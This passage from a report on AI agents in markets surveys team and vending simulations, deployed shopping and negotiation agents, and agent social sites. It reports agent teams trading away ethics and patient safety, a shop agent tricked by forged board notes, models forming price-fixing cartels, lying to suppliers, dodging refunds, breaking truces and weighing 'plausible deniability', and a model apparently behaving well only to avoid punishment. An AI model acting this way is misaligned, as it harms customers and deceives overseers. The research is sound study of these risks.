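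Patel also expects companies to grow, because Coase's theory implies that a firm expands when it becomes cheaper to coordinate work inside it. But agents also make it cheaper to buy from outside, as Shahidi and colleagues argue, which favours smaller firms. Whether firms grow or shrink depends on which of these costs falls faster. Patel doubts that one company would take over the whole economy, because a company's internal plans become unrealistic unless profits and losses correct them.

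Patel gives this picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right, and I think the best objection to it is in a footnote to the essay. The AI managers would know everything about the company, but its shareholders would know about as little as they do today. Staffing the company with copies of one chief executive would remove disagreement, along with the people who might have noticed that the chief executive was wrong.

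A reader of the essay objects that the workers a company replaces are also customers. The money saved on their wages would stay in the economy, because it would go to owners, who would spend or invest it, or to customers through lower prices. But companies would have less reason to make what the former workers need.

### Two worried accounts

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch described a "production web" scenario in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. Companies first adopt software that advises managers, then let it manage staff directly. The most automated companies negotiate faster and win business, so the others have to follow. Automated companies increasingly trade with each other in materials, construction and power, until they can operate without anyone else. Regulators can no longer follow the transactions, but goods are cheap, so few people complain and it is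 hard to prove harm in court. By the time people realise that the companies are pursuing production at the expense of human welfare, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies then use up resources that people need to survive.

People would have many chances to break this chain. Companies need land, licences and connections to the power grid, which governments can refuse, and shareholders can replace managers who stop serving them. If the AI systems did what their owners wanted, they would warn the owners along the way. On this view, AI with the wrong goals is a greater danger than competition. This argument is persuasive about the later steps but less so about the early ones, when owners are making money and other people bear the harm, as with the contract reviews above. An owner who slowed down alone would lose business without preventing much of that harm.

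*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their future even if every AI system obeys its owner. Economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over the work, companies need fewer employees, and governments get more of their revenue from AI-run companies and less from wages. Both then have less reason to care what ordinary people want. Wealthy AI-run companies can also influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder to slow further automation.

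People can have influence without being needed as workers. Pensioners vote, and shareholders collect dividends. Norway's government gets a large part of its revenue from oil and still serves its citizens well, but it was a democracy long before it found oil. Several countries that became rich from oil without democratic institutions are still autocracies. If the comparison with oil holds, it matters a great deal whether countries settle who owns and taxes AI-run companies before they come to rely on those companies for revenue.

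No experiment can test chains of events this long, but researchers have tested one link: whether a company of agents respects the same limits as a single agent.

### Simulated firms with fewer scruples

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams that acted as a consulting firm or a software company. They based ten consulting jobs on cases in which US federal agencies had penalised companies. In one job, the client wants to expand a regional bank and raise its profit margins. This job was based on the case of Countrywide, a lender that had pursued the same aims through discriminatory loans and paid $335 million to settle. In the simulated consulting firm, managers, specialists and interns emailed each other, and a communications director wrote the proposal. An LLM graded each proposal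 for business value and for ethics, using principles from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the consulting firms scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business value and 0.48 lower on ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more jobs, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score but a poor business score. But refusals explain only about a fifth of the ethics gap. Human raters, who judged 74 proposals without knowing how they were produced, gave the firms an average of 0.38 for ethics and the single agents 0.72.

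The transcripts suggest how the firms came to act unethically. Agents given narrow tasks, such as making financial projections, did them without considering whether the whole proposal was ethical. When an agent objected, colleagues ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it, so the communications director heard mostly from agents willing to cooperate. In the software company, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. One agent had designed a fairly balanced news recommender but still approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation.

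The gap varied between models. With the newer Opus 4.5, it fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting jobs and from 0.15 to 0.01 in a hospital task, but stayed at 0.14 for the news recommender. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored badly on ethics even as a single agent, and GPT-5-mini's teams often failed to send their emails in the right format.

### Leaving the problem to someone else

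In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used five Claude models to look for the cause and a remedy. In their hospital task, agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and every missed case is fatal. The agents are told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

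The experiment measures which goal the agents sacrifice when they cannot both catch enough sepsis cases and stay within the budget. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis. Catching 27 of them costs at least $1,445 per patient on average, even if the program treats nobody by mistake. Staying within the budget means treating at most 14 people, so at least half of the sepsis patients die.

Each team consisted of a project manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than single agents did, or 16 to 17 fewer of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with the two weaker models. But in a second task, a news recommender that had to choose between readership and accuracy, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while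 the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the hospital gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of members of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Each programmer was responsible for one part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to notice that it was sending sick people home. Agents that did notice sometimes ignored the problem, explained it away or said that somebody else should fix it.

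The researchers tried several remedies. One was a safety lead, a programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change anyone's code. Another was to have the project manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The table shows the average improvement over an ordinary team, in percentage points. The measure for the hospital task is the share of sepsis cases caught, and for the news task it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

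| Arrangement | Hospital | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24 | +12 |
| Team with a group chat | +13 | +4 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26 | +2 |
| Team with a safety document | +15 | +5 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | +32 | +9 |

A safety lead closed the gap in the hospital task but made no clear difference in the news task, where only the combination came close to matching a single agent. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help in either task, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

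When the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the hospital program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the single agent's 24-point advantage shrank to 4 points. In the news task, the same adjustment explained only 16% of the advantage, so other factors must also have contributed. The evidence that the lead and the document are effective is stronger than the evidence about why, because the researchers assigned those arrangements at random but could only observe whether agents tested their work and fixed problems.

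These results fit poorly with the idea of a company with a single mind. All nine agents were copies of one model working for one owner, yet they behaved differently from a single agent because each had its own job and view of the work. Patel imagines future systems that merge their copies' knowledge, which these teams could not do. Until such systems exist, an AI-run company will probably need some of the same roles as a human-run one.

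### A real shop

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a single agent ran a real business for about a month. The agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7 under the name Claudius, managed a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses. Claudius had to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

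Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods, such as Dutch products that employees had requested. But it lost money, and once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business, though it saw ways to fix most of the failures.

In December 2025, Anthropic reported on the shop's second phase. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, newer models (Sonnet 4 and 4.5) and new tools made the business profitable, and it expanded to New York and London. It still made legal errors, and customers could still manipulate it. AllMind's *Project Vend*, a summary of the second phase, adds that the shop gained systems for tracking stock and customers, and an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Because the model, tools and management all changed, the profit can't be credited to any one of them.

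Claudius did worse in the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal, where nearly 70 journalists dealt with it. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that they twice persuaded it to cut every price to zero, first by appealing to its "communist roots" and then by showing it forged notes from a board meeting that suspended the AI chief executive's authority. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave them away, and it ended more than $1,000 in debt.

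The forged notes exposed a weakness in using one agent to supervise another. Even a supervisor that refuses every unreasonable discount is useless if the shopkeeper believes anyone who says the supervisor has been suspended. A company could fix this fairly easily by accepting changes of authority only through a channel that customers can't write to. It is harder to make an agent resistant to persuasion in general without making it unpleasant or dishonest, as later Claude models showed in competition.

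### Rival shops in a simulation

Vending-Bench 2, also from Andon Labs, is a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the business faces daily fees, late deliveries and suppliers who try to exploit the agent. Each model starts with $500 and instructions to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance by the end of the year. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. In a July 2026 round described by TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, each agent knew that its rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which models they were. An owner therefore couldn't gain from strategic delegation by choosing a model with a reputation for toughness.

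Claude Opus 4.6 showed few scruples in either version. Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, reports that the model recruited all three of its Arena rivals into a price-fixing cartel. In the solo version, it got a 40% price cut from a supplier by falsely claiming to buy from nobody else. It also avoided paying refunds, and listed this among its successful strategies at the end of the year.

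Anderson writes that Anthropic attributed such behaviour to two parts of Claude's training, one that taught business skills and one that taught resistance to adversarial agents. Claudius had lacked both abilities. Training a model not to give its stock away may have taught it to treat everyone as an opponent, although Anthropic's explanation doesn't establish that. Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, and Anderson says the behaviour disappeared.

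Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better but still accepted invitations to fix prices in the Arena. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 4 of 12 runs, and Claude Fable 5, a later model, did so in 9 of 12. A gap that large would occur by chance about 10% of the time even if the two models were equally prone to collude. In five Arena runs, however, Fable 5 started every cartel, while GPT-5.5 never joined one.

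The models' written reasoning is also worrying. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude. The older Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics when it declined, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* suggests that Opus 4.8 did so to avoid being punished. If so, it might behave worse when it expects nobody to check.

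Agents that agree to fix prices don't necessarily keep the agreement. In the July round, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them all $1.50, then cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). Suppose 90 customers buy from the cheapest of three machines and split evenly if prices are equal. Sol would make a profit of $19.50 on 30 drinks if it kept the agreement, but $57.60 on all 90 if it undercut its rivals by a cent, at least until they responded. The one-cent cut barely helps customers, though it might start a price war that would save them much more.

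TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces in those runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Claude Opus 5 also recognised that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, and later proposed similar schemes anyway.

### From vending machines to large companies

Large companies' agents would probably collude less openly than those in the Arena. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* notes that the models knew they were in a simulation, where breaking the law harms no one. Their instructions also put profit above everything else. A large company has lawyers who can forbid its agents to email competitors, and it risks heavy fines if they do. Such a ban would be less effective against agents that keep prices high just by watching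 each other's prices, as they did in the pricing experiments.

Critch's argument depends on competition rewarding companies that drop their scruples, and the Arena evidence for this is mixed. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessor and made less money in the solo version. But Fable 5, which started all the cartels, finished behind both of its rivals. In July, Opus 5 broke far more truces than Sol but ended with slightly less money, about $7,000 compared with about $7,400. Kimi K3 broke the fewest truces and made only $3,200. Models differ in business skill as well as honesty, so a fair test would run the same model with and without permission to deceive.

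The findings about teams seem more relevant to large companies, because a bigger organisation divides its work further and gives each agent a smaller share of the responsibility. All the teams in these two studies had fewer than 20 agents, though. Shen and colleagues varied the size and structure of 90 consulting firms and found that neither made much difference to the ethics gap, but a company with 10,000 agents could have kinds of failure that are impossible in such small teams.

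Real AI-run shops have also been small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven vending machines with just over $14,000 in total sales, or about $2,000 each. In the talk *Vending-Bench* (2026), co-founder Petersson explains that the company has since moved into cafes and stores. None of these businesses tests whether a successful AI-run company can copy itself into new industries, let alone whether governments would stop listening to their citizens. A chain with similar branches could at least test the more immediate claims by having agents run half of them and people run the other half for a year, then comparing profits, complaints and legal breaches.

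## What deployed agents have been seen to do

Most agents in use in late 2026 have one job, such as agreeing terms with a supplier or finding a pair of shoes, and few do anything as broad as running a shop. These single-job agents usually deal with a person or an ordinary website.

### Negotiating with suppliers

Walmart's programme is the best documented. In a pilot, it invited 100 of its smaller suppliers to negotiate with a chatbot from the software company Pactum. The suppliers provided things that Walmart uses but doesn't sell, such as shopping carts and fleet services. According to Harvard Business Review results quoted by ProcureCon Supply Chain, a trade conference, the chatbot reached an agreement with 64% of the suppliers, against a target of 20%, and took 11 days on average. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and got longer to pay.

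Companies don't negotiate at all with the vast majority of their suppliers because their staff don't have the time, according to a Procurement Magazine (2026) feature on Pactum. The 1.5% is therefore probably a gain over leaving the old terms alone, and the figures don't show whether the chatbot bargains better than a human buyer. The gain is still worth having, and it fits the prediction by Shahidi and colleagues that cheap agents would take on tasks that weren't previously worth anyone's time.

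Some of Walmart's gain must have come from its suppliers. A lower price only moves money from one side to the other, and later payment can leave the two worse off in total. Suppose Walmart can borrow at 5% a year and a small supplier at 12%. Paying a $100,000 bill 30 days later is worth about $410 to Walmart but costs the supplier about $990. The supplier might still agree if it got something else in return or feared losing the account.

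In the supply-chain simulation described earlier, each extra round of bargaining cost 10% of the profit. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a delay of these 11 days costs only 0.3%. Unless a delay leaves shelves empty, real companies probably lose much less from slow agents than the simulated companies did.

Harvard Business Review published the Walmart figures before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they describe an older kind of software than today's LLM agents. Walmart has since extended the programme to transport rates and some goods it resells. Pactum counts more than 50 large companies as customers, with $55 billion of spending under management. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) confirms that the agents' terms are binding.

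Pactum also advertises that 82% of suppliers preferred negotiating with its software to negotiating with a person. A vendor chooses which figures to publish, and suppliers who disliked the idea may never have started a negotiation. *Pactum's AI Contract Negotiations*, a business-school case on the Walmart and Maersk pilots, reports savings and higher supplier engagement, but also difficulty maintaining supplier relationships.

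### Shopping for consumers

Consumer agents became a mass product in September 2026, when Meta launched Muse in the United States. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that can open a browser, fill out forms, book travel, buy things and negotiate for its user. Each Muse runs on its own virtual computer in Meta's cloud. A second agent on the same machine, called the Sentinel, must approve everything Muse sends to the internet, and asks the user when necessary. Muse pays with a single-use card number, so it never handles the user's real card details.

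Unlike the agents in Project Deal, Muse asks the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase. In the British version, launched in November, the user must approve each purchase even after connecting the shop and saving a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). This should prevent purchases that the user plainly doesn't want. It offers less protection against mediocre ones, because the user doesn't see the better products that Muse missed.

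Two weeks after its launch, Muse was the top app in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT (CBS News, *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*, 2026). By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that people use it most for shopping.

However, an account is not evidence of a purchase, and people often use "shopping" to mean looking. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in October that few customers buy through outside agents, because the agents still don't work very well and take no less effort to use than the shop's own site. Both men have a commercial interest in what they say, but both could be right if millions of people ask Muse to compare headphones and then buy them themselves.

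Meta also advertises that Muse can sell a user's car for more. Checking this would require knowing what the owner would have got for the same car without Muse, or randomly choosing which sellers get Muse and comparing their sale prices with those of the other sellers.

### What people say they would delegate

Surveys suggest that people would rather have help with shopping than hand it over to an agent. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) describes a Vogue Business survey in which only 31% of respondents would outsource shopping to an AI agent, even one tailored to their taste and purchase history. In the same survey, 24% trusted chatbots' recommendations and summaries, while 72% would keep their card details from an AI, 46% their browsing history and 40% their location.

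In a National Retail Federation survey from November 2026, about half of holiday shoppers planned to use AI in some way, which includes asking a chatbot for gift ideas. Visits to shopping sites from AI assistants rose by 693% in the 2025 holiday season, but they may still have been a small share of all visits. If assistants had accounted for 0.1% of visits before the rise, they would have accounted for only about 0.8% after it.

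Companies can reduce the reluctance by changing the product. Muse's one-time card, for example, lets people delegate a payment without showing the agent their card details. They may still mind giving Meta a list of everything they buy, and Sataua points to the record $5 billion penalty that the US Federal Trade Commission imposed on the company. Meta says it keeps Muse conversations out of its advertising systems.

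The 31% will be harder to raise because the question already assumed an agent that knew the person's taste, but only 2% of respondents said that AI consistently understood their style. Similarly, agents in Project Swap correctly predicted which of two books their principals would prefer only 61% of the time.

Vogue Business asked about fashion and beauty, which many people enjoy shopping for. Someone who wouldn't let an agent choose a dress might let it buy printer paper or haggle with a phone company. Survey answers are also a weak guide to what people do once a product exists, particularly if their friends have started using it.

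### Whether a shop must let agents in

Amazon has been trying to block shopping agents, which are of little use if shops can turn them away. Its longest dispute is with the AI startup Perplexity, whose web browser, Comet, includes an optional agent. When a user asks for something from Amazon, the agent takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that it would not allow this. Comet did not identify its agent to websites, which made the agent hard for Amazon to block.

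Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under American anti-hacking law. Perplexity replied that Amazon really wanted to suppress a competitor that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems, but an appeals court put the order on hold.

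The appeals court then cancelled the order in August. The law punishes anyone who accesses a computer without authorisation, and Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, concluded that it was probably the user who accessed Amazon, using the agent only as a tool. Comet runs on the user's own machine, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court left its ruling in place in September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

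The ruling may not help Muse, which browses from a computer in Meta's cloud. Amazon blocked Muse on 20 September, 12 days after its launch, and TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. People who sent Muse to the shop saw a notice that an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". The next day, Amazon filed a new version of its complaint against Perplexity. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) notes that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. The appeals court's reasoning may help Amazon with this approach, because a customer who counts as the shop's visitor is also the one breaking its terms.

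Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, appears to store customers' login details, and bypasses the personalised parts of its pages. Meta had already said at launch that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Amazon could also lose advertising income, which is $68.6 billion a year and nearly 10% of its revenue, because an agent can skip the advertisements. In November, the companies were discussing how to end the block, and Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, reported that advertising and search results were two major issues. Jassy has said that outside agents would have to offer a "fair exchange of value".

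The terms of such a deal will partly determine who gains from shopping agents. Suppose a company sells a lamp for $30 and spends $3 on Amazon advertisements. If agents ignore advertisements, the company could cut its price to $27, keep the $3, or lose it to a higher Amazon commission. The customer gains only in the first case. In the simulated car rental market, sellers recovered about 55% of the fee revenue that assistants had cost them. If Meta instead agrees to have Muse favour products that sellers pay to promote, its users' agent will work partly for the shop.

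### How often agents meet other agents

The laboratory markets in earlier sections mostly had agents on both sides, or several agents competing for the same customers. Most deployed agents work for one party and deal with something much less adaptable. *Agents* (Choudary, 2026) calls this a "lopsided agent economy". Muse may have a lot of information about its user, but on the sellers' side it mostly sees catalogues and websites. A traveller's agent may have data showing that she would leave a day early for a direct flight, but it can only choose among the fares the airline has published.

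Hiring is one of the first markets with AI tools on both sides. The job site Indeed has one agent that applies for jobs on a candidate's behalf and another that finds and contacts candidates for employers. Indeed temporarily paused the fully automatic version of the candidates' agent after feedback from employers. In principle, the two agents could find matches that neither side would have thought of, for example if a candidate would accept a lower title for more interesting work. To do this, they would have to exchange more than a CV and a job description.

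| Deployed system | Acts for | Deals mainly with |
|---|---|---|
| Pactum's negotiator | A large buyer | People at its suppliers |
| Muse and Comet | A consumer | Shops' websites |
| Indeed's application agent | A job seeker | Employers, some of which use AI tools |
| Petrol-pricing software | A petrol station | Drivers, and rivals' software through posted prices |

Nobody appears to have counted the deals with an LLM agent on both sides, but a rough calculation suggests that few private sales do. The US and Canada have about 300 million adults, so about one in 30 had set up Muse by October. If buyers and sellers met at random and everyone with an account used it for every deal, about one sale in 900 would have a Muse on both sides. People who trade a lot online are probably more likely to have an agent, which would raise the figure, but most users surely don't use theirs for every deal.

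The share of sales with two agents would grow quickly with adoption. If three in ten adults had an agent, nearly one sale in ten would have an agent on each side. Meta also wants its agents to deal with each other directly. Zuckerberg told analysts in October that "billions of Muses in a network" could get more done by working together, and that Meta wants to build a large network as quickly as possible.

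### A social network for agents

The largest public gathering of agents so far is Moltbook, a discussion site similar to Reddit that opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote, and people can read along. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts more than two million registered agents. The studies of Moltbook discussed here date from its first weeks, when it attracted much publicity.

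*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that a tenth of the posts on Moltbook received 96.64% of all upvotes, a more unequal split than in human social and economic systems. Attention to individual agents was less concentrated. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) finds that the top tenth of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. If agents in a market judged sellers by votes, a few sellers might likewise get nearly all the customers. But some of the inequality on Moltbook may have come from how the site chose which posts to display.

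Researchers disagree about whether the agents on Moltbook were really socialising. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. They report that agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of the community they posted in, and enforced those norms on others. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests instead that the site may be mostly a "thin simulacrum" of human behaviour online, with little sustained exchange.

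These findings are compatible, because an agent can pick up a forum's style from the posts it reads without ever holding a conversation. The models' training data also includes many human discussions, so agents on a site that looks like Reddit may behave like Reddit users without having learned anything from each other. In the naming game described earlier, researchers could reset the agents' memories and watch a convention form from nothing, which nobody can do with a live website.

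It is also unclear how much of Moltbook the agents produced on their own initiative. People set the agents up, and an owner can tell an agent exactly what to post, or write the post and have the agent submit it. Readers can't tell from the finished text whether an owner did either. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* nevertheless states that there are no human users in the interaction loop. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) warns that the site's novelty and speed raise questions about the validity of the data.

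Human steering would distort some findings much more than others. Suppose people wrote only one post in 50, but all of those posts ended up in the most popular tenth. Human-written posts would then make up a fifth of the popular posts, the ones journalists quote. The average length of a comment thread would hardly change. Moltbook is therefore better evidence about broad patterns of activity than about any one striking post.

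### The AI Village

The AI Village is much smaller, and its observers know more about what the agents are doing. AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks AI capabilities, gives agents from several developers their own computers, a group chat, email and a shared goal that lasts one to three weeks. Kozobarich (2026), in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed the Village as an outside observer. The Village started with four agents running for two hours a day and has grown to 27 running for eight hours. Their goals have included opening merchandise shops, reducing global poverty and forecasting the effects of AI.

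Because the Village has run for more than a year, it reveals problems that a ten-round negotiation can't. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarises it and works from the summary. Some information is lost, so agents repeat work they have already done. Kozobarich describes a second problem, harder to spot, in which a summary keeps a conclusion but drops the doubts that went with it. In a later session, the agent treats the conclusion as settled, and other agents may build on it.

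The same thing could happen to an agent that represents someone for weeks. Suppose a buyer offers $65 for a bicycle if the brakes work, and the seller's agent records only "buyer agreed to $65". A week later, the agent turns down a firm offer of $60 because it treats the bicycle as sold. A better negotiator working from the same note would make the same mistake.

Writing more down hasn't solved the problem. The Village's agents write onboarding guides but don't point new agents to them, and they record lessons they later have to relearn. They can now search the Village's whole history, but the records still have little effect on what they do.

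Kozobarich calls the Village a field site, not a controlled experiment. Its agents and goals keep changing, so nobody can say whether 27 agents do better or worse than four. The agents also all work for one organisation, and none loses when another does well. Their memory problems probably also apply to agents that represent people or organisations, but their fairly cooperative behaviour may not. Baronchelli mentions incidents in 2026 in which agents coordinated without anyone's permission, including a group that organised itself inside a test environment.

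### What earlier automation did

Much simpler programs have been dealing with each other for years, and some of their failures have been expensive. In 2011, two Amazon sellers' pricing programs raised the price of a biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*, to $23,698,655.93. Michael Eisen, a biologist who watched the price climb, worked out the rules the programs were following. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other charged about 1.27 times as much as the first. Either rule is reasonable against a seller who bases prices on costs, but together they raised both prices by about 27% each round, enough to take a $100 book past $23 million in 52 rounds.

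An LLM agent probably wouldn't ask $23 million for a textbook, because its training data contains plenty of information about textbook prices. It could more easily settle on a price that is wrong but plausible, which a price cap set to block a $23 million book would miss. Some Gemini sellers in Lee's simulated markets, for example, kept their prices well above the monopoly price.

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to the official investigation, one trigger was a program selling about $4.1 billion of stock-market futures, which are contracts to trade at a set price on a later date. Each minute, the program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly traded them back and forth, which raised the volume without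 adding lasting buyers. The program responded by selling faster.

The futures stopped falling after the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. A company that ran a market for LLM agents could pause it in a similar way, but deals made by email or across thousands of websites have no single operator who could pause them all. LLM agents are slower than trading programs, which gives people more time to step in. But the firms trading in 2010 had each built their own software, while thousands of representative agents may run on the same model and react to the same news in the same way, like the simulated drivers who all crowded onto one road.

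The best evidence of harm to customers comes from the German petrol stations mentioned earlier. The economists Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu did not know which stations had adopted pricing software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as a station changing its prices more often and reacting faster to rivals. A station might adopt the software because its profits are already changing, which would make the software look responsible. To deal with this, the researchers used the decisions of each brand's headquarters, which don't depend on conditions at a single station.

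Stations with no local competitor did not earn higher margins after adopting the software, though software that simply forecast demand better should have helped them too. In two-station markets, margins rose 28%, but only where both stations had adopted it. If a station had been making 8 cents a litre, that rise would add about €1.10 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

The increase took about a year to appear, which suggests that the programs had to learn not to undercut each other. LLM agents may not need that long. In Anthropic's pricing game, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. A company could also tell its LLM agent in plain language to compete harder, but a careless prompt could make the agent compete less without anyone noticing.

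### Missing comparisons and private records

The petrol study was possible because German stations have to report every price change to a public database, and because stations without competitors provided a comparison. Neither condition usually holds for LLM agents. Pactum's negotiations are private, and so are a user's conversations with Muse. As Baronchelli says, people will see only the outcome of most exchanges between agents.

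Complaints won't fill the gap either, because people may not notice when their agent gets them a poor deal, as the fairness ratings in Project Deal suggest.

Complete records would help but might not settle what caused an outcome. After the Flash Crash, regulators could examine individual trades but still took nearly five months to publish their explanation. Almost five years after the crash, US prosecutors charged a London trader with contributing to it by placing large orders he intended to cancel. With LLM agents, investigators would also have to work out why a model chose one message over another, and rerunning the model with the same prompt might produce a different message.

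Simply comparing people who use agents with people who don't would mislead, because early users of Muse may already be keen bargain hunters who would have paid less than others even without it. Walmart could avoid this problem by choosing at random which suppliers hear from the chatbot, which hear from a human buyer and which keep their old terms.

Amazon's block on Muse could serve as an accidental experiment, because it cut off every user at once. Suppose that Muse users paid an average of $50 for a certain kind of headphones before the block and $53 after it, while other customers' average rose from $51 to $52. Subtracting the $1 rise among other customers leaves $2 as an estimate of what Muse had been saving its users. The estimate would be shaky, since Muse had access to Amazon for only 12 days and its first users were unusual. If Amazon and Meta reach a deal, restoring access would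 allow a better test with many more people, but the companies would have to release the data.

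## Rules for agents that deal with each other

Amazon shut Muse out. A market's operator can instead let agents in and change the procedure they use to reach a deal. Researchers can compare such procedures by running the same agents under each one.

### A procedure that rewards honest answers

Some markets match people to places without using prices, as when hospitals take on junior doctors or cities assign pupils to schools. Many of them use deferred acceptance, a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each applicant submits a ranking, and a computer program applies for them, starting with their first choice. An employer with one job provisionally keeps the best applicant so far and rejects the rest, who move on to their next choice, and the matches become final when the applications stop.

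Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each want one of three jobs. Employer Z will take anyone.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X | Y | Z |
| Ben | X | Y | Z |
| Cara | Y | X | Z |
| Employer X | Ana | Ben | Cara |
| Employer Y | Ben | Cara | Ana |

Ana and Ben both apply to X, which keeps Ana. Cara applies to Y, which holds her application until Ben applies, then rejects her because it prefers him. X turns her down too, so she ends up at Z. The result is stable, meaning that no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the match they got. Cara would prefer to work for Y, but Y would not give up Ben for her.

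Ben lost nothing by naming X first, although he had no chance there. Under an older procedure that Boston once used for its schools, every acceptance is final immediately. Y would give its job to Cara in the first round, and Ben would be left with Z. He would have done better by pretending that Y was his first choice. Under deferred acceptance, no applicant can gain by lying, whatever the others do.

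Hoshino and colleagues tested both procedures, and several others, in markets with five applicants and five employers. The agents used GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and every agent knew everyone's preferences, which makes it easier to find a profitable lie. For comparison, the agents also negotiated freely for up to 30 rounds.

Deferred acceptance produced a stable result in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When agents negotiated freely with randomly assigned partners in each round, the best setting reached only 60%. Letting applicants choose whom to talk to helped, and in three settings it produced a stable result almost every time, but most rates were still below 70%.

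The agents were also more honest than people. In two markets with preferences taken from an earlier experiment on human subjects, 95% of the agents' rankings under deferred acceptance were truthful, compared with about 55% of the people's. Some agents named the procedure and its best strategy in their reasoning, although their prompts mentioned neither. They had probably learned this from their training data, so they might be less honest under a procedure that nobody has written about.

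Under the Boston procedure, where applicants can gain by lying, many of the agents misreported their preferences. Those that did often got a better place, sometimes leaving another applicant worse off. People also misreport under this procedure, but in experiments they have had trouble working out which lie would help them. A loophole that does little damage among people could therefore do more damage among agents.

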